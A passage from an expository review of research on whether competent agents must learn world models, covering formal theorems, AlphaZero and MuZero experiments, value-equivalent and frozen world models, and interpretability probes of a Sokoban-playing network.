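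This explanation also weakens the case that the original theorem is about general competence. A robot could do perfectly on the goals in the proof with a table of probabilities, some arithmetic and a random walk, yet be very bad at getting to the dock quickly. Harwood and colleagues call the class of goals unnatural and observe that succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. If so, the theorem's assumption is close to its conclusion. Richens and colleagues could reply that they see these goals as simple navigation tasks, and that an agent able to achieve every goal up to some depth can also achieve these. That reply is sound, but it remains open whether an agent must learn the same things to be competent at ordinary tasks. Cifuentes notes that his result might not hold if slowness were penalized. He adds that if the goals were defined by what the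 agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks alike could be optimal without knowing any transition probability.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies goals of this last sort, in which the agent bets, before acting, on whether a given series of actions will produce a certain observation. Nayebi concludes that under partial observability, low regret alone does not make the underlying transition function recoverable. This is compatible with Cifuentes's theorem, whose goals refer to the true states. In Nayebi's setting, the examiner can recover the agent's predictions about observations, but needs more than one bet for each prediction. A bet at even odds shows only whether the agent's choices treat the observation as more likely than not, which is again just an inequality. To find the probability itself, the examiner can make the agent choose between betting on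 the observation and taking a lottery ticket, and vary the ticket's chance of winning. The chance at which the agent switches is the probability it assigns to the observation.

Nayebi also requires competence only on average, rather than at every goal. The argument relies on a wrong bet losing more when the probabilities are further apart. Betting on an outcome with probability 0.1 over one with probability 0.9 loses 89 per cent of the achievable success, while betting on 0.49 over 0.51 loses only 4 per cent. An agent with a low average loss can therefore make many mistakes on near toss-ups but few on clear cases, and the clear cases are enough to estimate the probability roughly. This version applies to policies that choose at random, and it fits the experiment by Richens and colleagues, whose agents did well on average but very badly at some goals.

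Another of Nayebi's theorems concerns memory. Suppose the four rooms look alike, and a step north from the middle of the wall leads through a doorway in one room but is blocked in another. If the robot's internal state is the same in both places, it must place the same bet in both, and one of the bets will be badly wrong. A robot that does well on such bets must therefore remember something that distinguishes the two rooms. It need not distinguish places where the bets turn out the same. In general, these proofs can show that an agent must encode something only if its goals test it.

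### Competence that comes in pieces

Real agents are good at some things and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that this is unavoidable for a large class of agents if goals can be arbitrarily deep. Their proof covers deterministic policies that choose an action using only the current state and the goal. If such a policy is suboptimal at even one goal, no upper bound below 1 on its failure rate holds for all goals.

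The argument is that small shortfalls multiply. Suppose the agent achieves some goal 95 per cent as often as the best possible agent. If a harder goal requires achieving the first one 14 times, returning to the starting state in between, the agent will succeed less than half as often as the best agent. With 90 repetitions, it will succeed less than a hundredth as often.

Theorem 1 still holds despite this result, because it fixes a maximum depth. But the result undermines Richens and colleagues' conclusion that, for any failure rate below 1, the recovered model becomes arbitrarily accurate if the goals are deep enough. The imperfect agents that Lu and colleagues consider can't keep their failure rate δ fixed as the depth n grows. Over all goals, 1 − δ eventually shrinks faster than n grows, so the bound gets worse again.

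Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in n attempts. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is δ, with δ below one half, its choices determine an estimate with

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

where n is now the number of attempts. For an agent that makes no mistakes, this is a large improvement. With 100 attempts and P = 0.5, the possible error is 0.005, compared with 0.05 from Theorem 1. The advantage disappears as the agent gets worse. At δ = 0.2, the new bound is 0.092 and the old one 0.056. More attempts don't help much either, because the term with P(1 − P) does not depend on n. Exactly 50 successes and exactly 51 are almost equally likely, so a slightly imperfect agent may choose either, and with more attempts there are more such near-ties.

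For goals at which an agent does badly, Lu and colleagues showed how to construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy would count as competent. Suppose a robot pushes against a wall whenever its goal lies on the other side. This behaviour would be sensible if the wall had a gap, so an examiner who assumed that the robot was competent would recover a floor plan with a gap. The proof guarantees only a small minimum error in the false model. If an agent with ten steps fails half the time at goals that could be achieved with certainty, and the allowed failure rate is 0.1, some transition probability in the false model must be wrong by more than 0.02. The error can be much larger, as it is with the wall.

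An examiner thus has to find out which transitions the agent has mastered before trusting what its choices imply. Lu and colleagues propose an algorithm for this that takes the true transition probability as an input and certifies the transition if that probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply. They suggest getting the true probability from a simulator, from recorded data or by measuring it. The estimate doesn't use the true probability, so the method can audit an agent in a well-understood environment. Among other uses, Richens and colleagues hope to extract new knowledge about a poorly understood environment from an agent that has mastered it, but this method can't do that because certifying a transition requires knowing its true probability.

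Lu and colleagues tested whether certification predicts success in a maze of 625 cells. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent regularly fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. It behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops when they instead placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. These agents, too, planned with a model fitted to random steps, so the test shows that the method can find the accurate parts of a model when the agent is already known to have one.

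Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, they prove that an agent able to carry out a set of basic intentions, such as picking up any block with nothing on top of it, across many tasks must have a partial world model. This model predicts the results of the actions that serve those intentions and may omit everything else.

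### Regulators, reactive robots and causes

The claim that successful control requires a model is much older than these proofs. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, under the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which Conant and Ashby interpret as the model. This policy may even be to take the same action in every state. For example, a robot in a corridor with the dock at the east end could do perfectly by always driving east, and by this standard that policy would be a model of the corridor.

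Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) defend a version of the old idea in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They proved that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as new sensory input arrives. They accept that the beliefs may be trivial and that the observer imposes the model from outside. The work of Richens and colleagues also involves an observer, who sets the goals and does the calculation, but the result has to match the true dynamics within a stated error, a condition that "always east" would not meet.

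The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in his 1991 paper *Intelligence without representation*. He argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from a tight loop between sensing and acting, without internal representations of the world. For example, a robot that can look at a wall doesn't need to remember it. The proofs support Brooks for agents with narrow or immediate goals, since the policy for a single goal contains little information about the environment, and Theorem 2 doesn't require a policy for immediate goals to encode any of the probabilities. They count against him for agents that must choose well between long courses of action before seeing how either turns out, because sensing the present doesn't reveal how likely future steps are to succeed. Even then, the proofs only require the information to be somewhere in the policy,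 and Brooks mainly objected to explicit representations that engineers design.

In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt had published a related theorem about agents that face changes to the environment instead of changes of goal. It shows that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes to the environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. For example, suppose a lamp and a fan always come on together when the robot presses a switch. The transition function predicts both, which is enough for any goal involving the lamp or the fan. But it doesn't show whether the fan's current runs through the lamp, which the robot would need to know if someone took out the bulb.

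Nayebi adds that even a perfect transition function can't answer some questions about single events. If the robot's wheels slipped on a step north, the function gives the odds of a slip on a step east, but it doesn't determine whether the wheels would have slipped on that occasion if the robot had gone east instead.

### From the theorem to real agents

Theorem 1 doesn't cover the best-known game-playing programs, because they don't take goals as inputs. AlphaZero is trained only to win, and DQN only to raise the score. AlphaZero can't be given a choice between, for example, losing a rook at most four times in ten and losing it more often. The closest result, by Harwood and colleagues, holds for optimal policies, which neither program is known to have. It also concerns only how much information a policy contains, not which facts about the game.

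Robots and language models that follow instructions are closer to what the theorem describes. On a conference poster for *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues name PaLM-E, RT-2 and π0, which control robots, as highly competent agents without an explicit model. Applying the theorem to one of these systems would require measuring its failure rate on deep either-or goals, in an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities. The experiments with the 20-state environment don't do this. Ordinary instructions, such as putting a cup in a sink, test far fewer transitions than the theorem's goals do. A robot that reliably carries out many such instructions has probably learned how cups behave when gripped, but the theorem gives no reason to think it has learned about events that don't affect any of its tasks.

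The poster sums up the main consequence as "No model-free path to AGI". This is true if "model-free" describes a finished policy that contains no information about the consequences of actions, but it doesn't follow if the term describes the training method. The theorem applies to a policy however it came about, and it leaves open whether an ordinary model-free method could produce one that satisfies its conditions. Richens and colleagues say their result removes a key motivation for model-free methods, since the agent has to learn the dynamics either way. But learning them implicitly, while practising the tasks, might still be easier than building an explicit model.

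A policy can also encode a model without using it. A robot could contain nothing but a long table that lists each either-or goal with the correct first move beside it. For the floor of 100 cells, with four actions and 25 attempts per goal, about a million rows would cover every transition. The examiner could compute the whole transition function from this table to within the theorem's error. Yet the robot only looks up the goal and makes the listed move, and no part of it predicts what an action would lead to. The theorem establishes only that somebody or some training process must have put the information into the table.

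Richens and colleagues write that the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the model is used in any specific way, such as for planning. They also decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows. Of the meanings of "knowing" that apply to the four-room robot, the theorem comes closest to showing that the agent predicts the consequences of its actions, but the prediction may occur only in the examiner's calculation. To find out whether an agent makes predictions and acts on them, researchers have to look inside it, as they have done with some trained networks.

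The method can also miss knowledge that an agent has. A robot might have memorised the floor perfectly but plan badly, and so choose wrongly on many either-or goals. The examiner would then recover a poor map from the robot's choices, although a probe (a small predictor trained to read facts out of the robot's internal activations) might find the accurate one.

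## Experiments comparing given rules with learned models

Researchers can test how much an agent depends on a supplied simulator by removing it and measuring the agent's performance. DeepMind did something close to this with MuZero, which kept most of AlphaZero's design but replaced the game rules used in its search with a learned model.

### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero has one neural network. It takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value v between −1 and 1, which estimates the result for the player about to move. The network starts with random parameters, so both outputs are uninformative at first.

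Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which in training consists of 800 simulations. The search builds a tree of positions with the current one at the top. Each simulation starts there and walks down the tree, always taking the move with the highest score. In the version that MuZero inherited, this score is roughly

Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value found so far after the move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of earlier simulations that took it, and N is the total number that took any move from that position. Suppose 80 simulations took move A, with P = 0.7 and Q = 0.55, and 20 took move B, with P = 0.3 and Q = 0.50. A scores 0.66 and B scores 0.68, so the next simulation tries B, even though A has the higher average value.

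When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network estimates the position's value, and the search includes this value in the average for every move along the path. If the game is over in that position, the search uses the true result instead. After 800 simulations, AlphaZero picks a move at random, with probability proportional to how often the search tried it. It plays both sides this way until the game ends with a result z of −1, 0 or 1.

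Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where p is the network's probability for each move and π is the share of simulations that took it. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, the second pulls the move probabilities towards the search's choices, and the third keeps the parameters small. If the search tried one move 600 times and another 200 times, the targets for these moves are 0.75 and 0.25. The search has looked at what follows from each move, so its choices are usually better than the network's first guess. A network that imitates them gives the next search a better starting point.

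Schrittwieser and colleagues list three uses of the rules in the search: computing the position after each move, excluding illegal moves, and recognising and scoring finished games. Silver and colleagues also used the rules to design the network's input and output. For example, the input for chess includes castling rights and the number of moves without progress, and the output has a place for each of 4,672 conceivable moves.

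AlphaZero played 100 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, winning 28 and drawing 72. Both programs had the exact rules, so the rules can't explain AlphaZero's advantage. It must come from the learned network, the different search method or the different hardware. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 80,000. Silver and colleagues credit the network with directing AlphaZero's search to the most promising moves.

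### MuZero's loop

MuZero learns three functions. The representation function turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a position.

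MuZero's search is nearly the same as AlphaZero's, but below the top of the tree it contains only hidden states. To consider a knight move followed by a reply, MuZero applies the dynamics function twice, without computing where the pieces would stand.

Training uses stored games. MuZero picks a moment t in one of them, computes the hidden state, and then applies the dynamics function to the next five actions that it actually took in that game. At each of these steps k it compares its outputs with what happened, and training reduces

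Σ over k = 0 to 5 of [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + c‖θ‖²

The reward error measures the difference between the predicted reward and the one received. The policy error measures the difference between the predicted move probabilities and the search's choices at that point in the stored game. In board games, the value target is the final result. In Atari games, which can last half an hour, it is the discounted reward over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of the value after those steps.

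MuZero's training loss covers only sequences of actions that MuZero actually took, so training never directly tests the model's predictions for other sequences. The loss also has no term for predicting pieces or pixels.

### What MuZero is still given

Schrittwieser and colleagues write in their abstract that MuZero plays "without any knowledge of the game rules". This is true of the search except at the top of the tree, where MuZero considers only the moves that the environment lists as legal. Deeper in the tree, the search can continue past the end of a game and may include illegal moves, though the network soon learns to give these low probabilities because they never occur in its games.

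People supplied much more outside the search. MuZero plays every training game in the real environment, where a program that contains the rules computes each new position and decides who has won. The main version used 20 billion frames of each Atari game, or about ten and a half years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The input for board games shows the pieces square by square, as AlphaZero's does. For chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues extended the input from the last eight positions to the last hundred so that MuZero could predict draws correctly. To make this change, they had to know how draws arise.

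AlphaZero's search can continue from any position in its tree, including positions that never occur in a real game. MuZero gets only complete games, each played from the start, so it had to learn the consequences of its moves from what is, in theorists' terms, weaker access to a simulator.

### Results with and without the rules

| Game | AlphaZero (2017), with the rules in its search | MuZero (2019), with a learned model in its search |
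|---|---|---|
| Chess | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish | Matched AlphaZero |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | Matched AlphaZero |
| Go | 60 wins and 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | Slightly stronger than AlphaZero |
| 57 Atari games | Not designed for them | Median score 2,041 per cent of a human tester's |

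The Atari scores are percentages on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 100. The best earlier agent, the model-free R2D2, had a median score of 1,921 per cent, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the 57 games. A version of MuZero that reused its stored games more heavily reached a median of 731 per cent with only 200 million frames per game.

MuZero reached superhuman play in board games by searching with a learned model instead of supplied rules. This partly answers the objection that famous RL systems owed their understanding to people. The comparison with AlphaZero, whose search was given the rules, isn't perfectly controlled, because MuZero also had a smaller network and a different training schedule. But Schrittwieser and colleagues also compared the trained programs in Go at different search times, and MuZero's learned model performed as well as AlphaZero's perfect one even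 at ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than the searches in training.

More search helped MuZero much less in Atari games than in Go. Atari scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations a move and then levelled off, perhaps because the model was less accurate than in Go. MuZero played well even when it used only its policy network, without search.

The search mattered more during training. For the game Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues kept the network size and amount of training the same but replaced MuZero's training method with Q-learning and removed the search. The resulting agent matched R2D2's final score, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and reached a much lower final score.

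MuZero scored 0 on the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge. If an agent never finds a reward, a model that always predicts zero reward and zero value fits all the agent's experience. MuZero's training would then do little to make its model represent the rooms, ladders and keys on the screen.

### Models that are right only about value

An agent can plan well with a model that omits or distorts much of its environment. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) explains why, using a calculation central to planning. Given a policy and a function v that assigns a number to every state, a planner computes the average of r + γv(s′) over the next states s′. A learned model is value equivalent to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if this calculation gives the same answers in both.

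The larger the sets of policies and functions, the fewer models give the right answers for all of them. For a floor of 100 cells with four actions, ruling out every model except the true transition function takes four policies, one for each action, and 100 functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others.

However, a planner can find an optimal policy using a model that doesn't give the right answer for every function. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that each policy has the same value in the model as in the environment. Many different models can meet this condition, and a policy that is optimal in any of them is also optimal in the environment, because equal values rank the policies in the same order.

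For example, suppose a lamp in the four rooms switches on or off at random, with even odds at each step. The robot's camera sees it, so the full state is the robot's cell and whether the lamp is on. Suppose also that a model is correct except that its lamp never changes. When the lamp is on, a step into an open cell has a 45 per cent chance of leading to the next cell with the lamp on and a 45 per cent chance of leading to the next cell with it off. The model predicts 90 per cent for the first outcome and 0 for the second.

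Counting slips as well, the model puts half of the probability on the wrong next states. For γ = 0.9, the simulation lemma then allows an error in value of up to 45, which guarantees nothing because values can differ by at most 10. The actual error is zero for every state; the cell next to the dock, for example, is worth 0.99 both in the model and in reality, whether the lamp is on or off. The robot plans perfectly with this model, although its predictions of whether the lamp will be on at the next step would be wrong half the time.

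Comparing scores could not distinguish the robot's model from a perfect one, because scores provide no evidence about anything that doesn't affect reward. If someone later made the reward depend on the lamp, the model would give wrong values.

A model can also be wrong about the parts of the environment that matter and still give correct values, as long as its errors cancel. Grimm and colleagues trained models of this kind on a standard four-room task. In one model, the agent often moved diagonally, which the real environment did not allow, but the model still gave the correct value for every policy.

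Ignoring irrelevant detail is most useful when a model is too small to capture everything. In their earlier paper, Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of models for three simple tasks. They trained some models to fit the observed transitions and others to be value equivalent. Agents that planned with the value-equivalent models performed better in every comparison on two of the tasks, and the differences were largest when capacity was most limited.

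Grimm and colleagues also proved, under some simplifications, that reducing MuZero's training loss reduces the model's error about the value of the policy collecting the data. But the theory guarantees optimal planning only if the model gives correct values for every deterministic policy. A floor of 100 cells with four actions has about 10⁶⁰ such policies, and MuZero's loss covers one at a time.

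### How accurate MuZero's model is

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how far MuZero's model falls short of that guarantee. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic and fully visible, the setting MuZero was designed for. They then gave the learned model and the true environment the same actions and compared the total rewards.

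For MuZero's own policy, the model's predictions were almost exact over a few steps, but the errors grew steadily with the number of steps, up to the ten (five in Breakout) for which the model was unrolled in training. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its data.

He and colleagues tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages, and each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about later, better policies, so a search with an early model could undervalue a good policy and miss it.

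He and colleagues then tested how well an agent can plan with such a model. To isolate the model's contribution, they removed the value network from the search and estimated values by playing random moves inside the model. They ran this search with the learned model and with the true one. With each model, one version of the search started from the policy network's action probabilities and the other from equal probabilities for all actions.

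| Game | Learned model, no suggestions from the policy network | Learned model, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, but far worse than with the true model | Better than the policy network alone, but by much less than with the true model |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the policy network alone, but by much less than with the true model |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy network alone |

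The policy network helped partly by keeping the search to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that the model's errors were smaller along the paths searched with the network's suggestions than along those searched without them. They suspect that MuZero succeeds less because it plans with the model than because training the model gives it a richer representation of values and policies.

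This seems to conflict with the result in Go, where the learned model served as well as the true rules. But in Go, MuZero kept both its policy network and its value network, so the search could stay close to moves that strong players make and didn't have to play games to the end. The Go result shows that the whole program works as well without the rules, while the experiments by He and colleagues show that the model alone can't replace the true environment, at least in these three games.

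### When planning helps

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separates the uses of search in MuZero by testing versions of the agent on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, two Atari games and three tasks with simulated bodies. Scores are scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

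| How the agent used its search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Looked only one step ahead, to compute training targets | 46.7 |
| Searched fully to compute training targets | 68.5 |
| Searched fully to choose actions in training, with one-step targets | 66.7 |
| Searched fully for both | 90.3 |
| Searched fully for both, and also when playing after training | 100 |

Search helped mostly during training, by providing better targets and leading the agent to better situations to learn from. It usually added little during play, but it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. Looking two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go.

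Hamrick and colleagues also had the trained agents plan with the true simulator instead of the learned model. This raised the median score across tasks by only about 2 percentage points. In Ms. Pacman, however, the score more than doubled with 625 simulations a move. That gain may overstate the benefit of planning, because the simulator also contained facts hidden from the player, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. With the learned model, 625 simulations a move left the median score 4.7 points below the agents' normal level, possibly because the model's errors built up.

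Agents with a perfect model could still perform badly because of errors in their other parts. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with one that tried all actions equally, scores fell sharply, even with the true simulator. The value network was unreliable for situations that follow from unusual moves, and this search explored those situations. AlphaZero can make the same kind of error because its value estimates are also learned.

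Hamrick and colleagues found the same limit when they tested agents on unfamiliar mazes in Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pacman. The agents had trained on 5, 10 or 100 other mazes. Planning with the learned model raised their scores very slightly up to 125 simulations a move and lowered them beyond that. The true simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but it made up for only part of what the agents had not learned about the new mazes, and their scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the test mazes.

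### Models that predict what the agent will see

MuZero's model might be inaccurate because its training leaves out much of what the agent observes. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by also training the model to reconstruct the agent's observations. The model became slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same.

Reconstruction matters much more in DreamerV3 than in MuZero. DreamerV3 learns to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, its own next internal state, and the pixels of the image, according to *MuDreamer* (2024), which introduces a variant without reconstruction. Hafner and colleagues tested which of these signals shape a useful internal state by stopping errors in reward and value from influencing it in one version, and errors in reconstruction in another. They found that DreamerV3 relies mainly on learning to predict its observations, a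 signal that doesn't depend on the task. MuZero may need reconstruction less because its search provides a detailed training target for every move, while DreamerV3 has no such search.

This experiment shows that learning to reconstruct images helps the agent collect reward, but not that the agent needs accurate predictions of the future. The policy also takes the internal state as input, so a better summary of the present would help by itself.

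Minecraft has been the main demonstration for the Dreamer agents. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to obtain a diamond, and each game is set in a new, randomly generated world. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found diamonds within 100 million steps of its own play, without human examples. Several other strong methods progressed as far as making an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

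According to Hafner and colleagues, Dreamer 4, trained only on recordings of play, got substantially further than VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that also learned from recordings, while using a hundredth of the data. To learn what the actions do, the model needs a record of the player's key presses for only a small share of the video.

After learning to predict the game, Dreamer 4 learns to imitate the recorded players and to predict rewards. It then practises inside the model, starting each imagined sequence from a recorded situation, while the training loss penalises its policy for moving too far from the one it learned by imitation. This penalty keeps the agent close to behaviour for which the model has data, much as the policy network does in MuZero's search.

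Dreamer 4's final score reflects both what the agent copied from the players and what it learned by practising inside the world model, so the score alone doesn't measure the model's contribution. But because the agent never practised in the game itself, any improvement on the recorded behaviour had to come through the model.

### Strong agents with weak models

A direct way to test whether a model can substitute for the environment is to freeze it, train a new policy entirely inside it, and then have that policy play the real game. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, using DreamerV3 and four other agents that learn to predict images or compressed versions of them. Each original agent had 100,000 steps of real experience, about two hours of play. The new policies learned by the same method, but only from the frozen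 model. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and scores run from −21, for losing every point, to 21.

| Agent | Original agent's score | Score of a new policy trained only in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In Pong, four of the original agents won easily, but no policy trained inside a frozen model won even half of its points on average. Lu, Xia and colleagues trained each original agent only once, so the exact figures could change with another run. They found the same pattern across 26 Atari games, where they tested every agent except DIAMOND, which required too much computation. The policies trained inside frozen models did worse than the original agents in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM.

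The models also made visible mistakes. When Lu, Xia and colleagues had an independently trained Pong player act inside them, balls vanished or reversed direction, a paddle disappeared, and one model stopped responding properly to the player's actions. These failures did not appear when the original agents played inside their own models, because each policy had developed together with its model. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate, even about things essential to reward, such as the ball.

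Lu, Xia and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn to win from a model this poor because the model only has to produce useful variations on the agent's recent experience, not be right about the whole game, and fresh data keep correcting it as the policy changes. If so, agents should perform worse when their model stops learning. To test this, they froze the models partway through training and let the policies continue. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER showed a weaker effect, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no consistent trend. Constant correction therefore explains only part of how agents succeed with poor models.

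Another part comes from the training loss. If the ball covers 4 pixels of a 64-by-64 image, a model that loses it still gets 99.9 per cent of the pixels right. An image-based loss weights objects by their size on the screen, while a value-equivalent loss weights them by their effect on reward. Lu, Xia and colleagues added a penalty for errors around the ball. They trained new models with and without the penalty on one fixed set of recorded play, then trained a policy on the images each model produced. The penalty raised the average real score by 5.8 points for DreamerV3, 8.6 for DIAMOND, 12.0 for TWISTER and 11.7 for Simulus. STORM stayed at −21 because its main fault was its poor response to actions.

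Even with the penalty, the best average was −1.0. The method also requires a person to decide in advance that the ball matters and to have it marked in the training images. That is easy in Pong but much harder for a rule or a physical law, which doesn't occupy a particular region of the screen.

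## What is found inside trained networks

An agent's scores and choices aren't enough to show whether it predicts the effects of its actions. Agents have won at Pong using models that lost track of the ball, and a lookup table could pass an examiner's either-or tests without predicting anything. Researchers can get better evidence by recording a network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and by changing them to see what the agent does.

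### How a probe and an intervention work

Suppose the four-room robot picks its moves with a network that has 128 activations in a middle layer, and a researcher wants to know whether they represent the room the robot is in. The researcher records the activations g over thousands of steps, notes the true room each time, and fits one list of weights wₖ for each room k. The resulting probe gives each room the score

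score(k) = wₖ · g

and names the room with the highest score. The robot's network stays fixed throughout. If the probe names the right room on new drives, the activations contain that information in a simple form.

The camera image may also contain the information being probed for in a simple form, so researchers fit a second probe to the raw input, and often a third to a copy of the network with random weights. If these do much worse than the probe fitted to the trained network, training must have added something.

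None of these checks shows that the network uses the information. Suppose each room has walls of a different colour, and the robot only drives towards the red lamp over the dock. The activations may still contain information about wall colour because nothing in training removed it. A probe could then identify the room almost perfectly, although the room has no influence on where the robot goes.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information found in its activations. The researcher adds the weights for the north-east room to the activations while the robot is somewhere else, and watches whether it starts to steer as if it were in the north-east room. A robot that follows the lamp would carry on as before. Other interventions set activations to zero (ablation) or replace them with activations recorded in a different situation (activation patching). Damaging almost any part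 of a network changes its behaviour somehow, so the researcher has to look for the specific change expected from the activations' supposed meaning. Researchers often also make equally large changes in random directions and compare the results.

### When a representation counts

Li and colleagues count a representation of the world as learned only if a simple function can read it from the activations but not from the input. They call it emergent if no simple function can read it from the output either. A representation of the robot's next move is therefore not emergent, because the network outputs that move. A representation is causal if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the expected way. Their example is a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and had a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. When its discoverers fixed that unit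 at one value, the network wrote favourable text, and when they fixed it at another, the network wrote unfavourable text. A representation is local if it explains what the network does only for some inputs, and Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems have only local representations.

A network could meet all these criteria without predicting the effect of any action. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) illustrated this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* by giving a planner the exact state and true dynamics of a simulated cart and pole, then adding random errors to the dynamics. The planner earned less reward as the errors grew, but a probe for the state scored perfectly throughout. To find out whether an agent knows what its actions do, researchers have to look for information about the future.

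### A plan inside a Sokoban player

The most complete case so far comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner may make the level unsolvable.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez et al., 2019) introduced a network for such tasks called the DRC. It learns by model-free RL and has no component for predicting what an action will do. It has three layers and runs through all three of them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels. Each channel is a grid of activations laid over the board, and the network carries these activations over from one move to the next. The DRC behaves as if it plans. It rivals or beats MuZero at Sokoban, and it solves more levels if it gets extra time to compute before its first move.

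Complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for plans inside a DRC they had trained. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does.

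They fitted probes for two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". Nobody can read these labels off the board, because they depend on what the agent does later. Each probe had 160 weights and received only the square's 32 activations, yet it predicted these labels far better than a probe given the same square of the raw board.

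When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive rounds of computation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several growing at once. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. If the agent had to stand still for five moves, the arrows became better predictions of what it would later do.

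To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long way for the player to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long way to push one of the boxes. Without intervention, the agent takes the short way. They added the probe's weights for "never" along the short way, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long way. The agent then took the long walk and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer they changed, compared with about 30 per cent when they added random vectors of similar size. For the box, the rates were 56, 73 and 81 per cent in the three layers, compared with 32, 31 and 4 per cent for random vectors.

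The intervention is applied to only a few squares, but the agent carries out a completely different solution. This is good evidence that the decoded plan guides its moves. It is weaker evidence about how the network computes where a push will lead, since we can read a plan from the activations without learning how the network produced it.

### The algorithm in the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, answered much of that question for another DRC, trained on 900,000 levels. They inspected all 96 of its channels and could read the plan directly from some, without a probe. For example, a high activation on a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box stands there, the player will push it right. They counted 59 path channels, which hold the future movements of boxes or the player. The other 37 hold the next move, the positions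 of objects, or nothing the team could interpret.

They tested this division by wiping what a channel had stored from the previous move and letting the network recompute it from the current board. Wiping the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while wiping the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. Wiping 37 path channels chosen at random still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels explains only part of the gap.

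They also edited channels to make the agent take a different move of their choice, and compared the results with edits based on probes.

| What they edited | How often the agent made the chosen move |
|---|---|
| Box-movement and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
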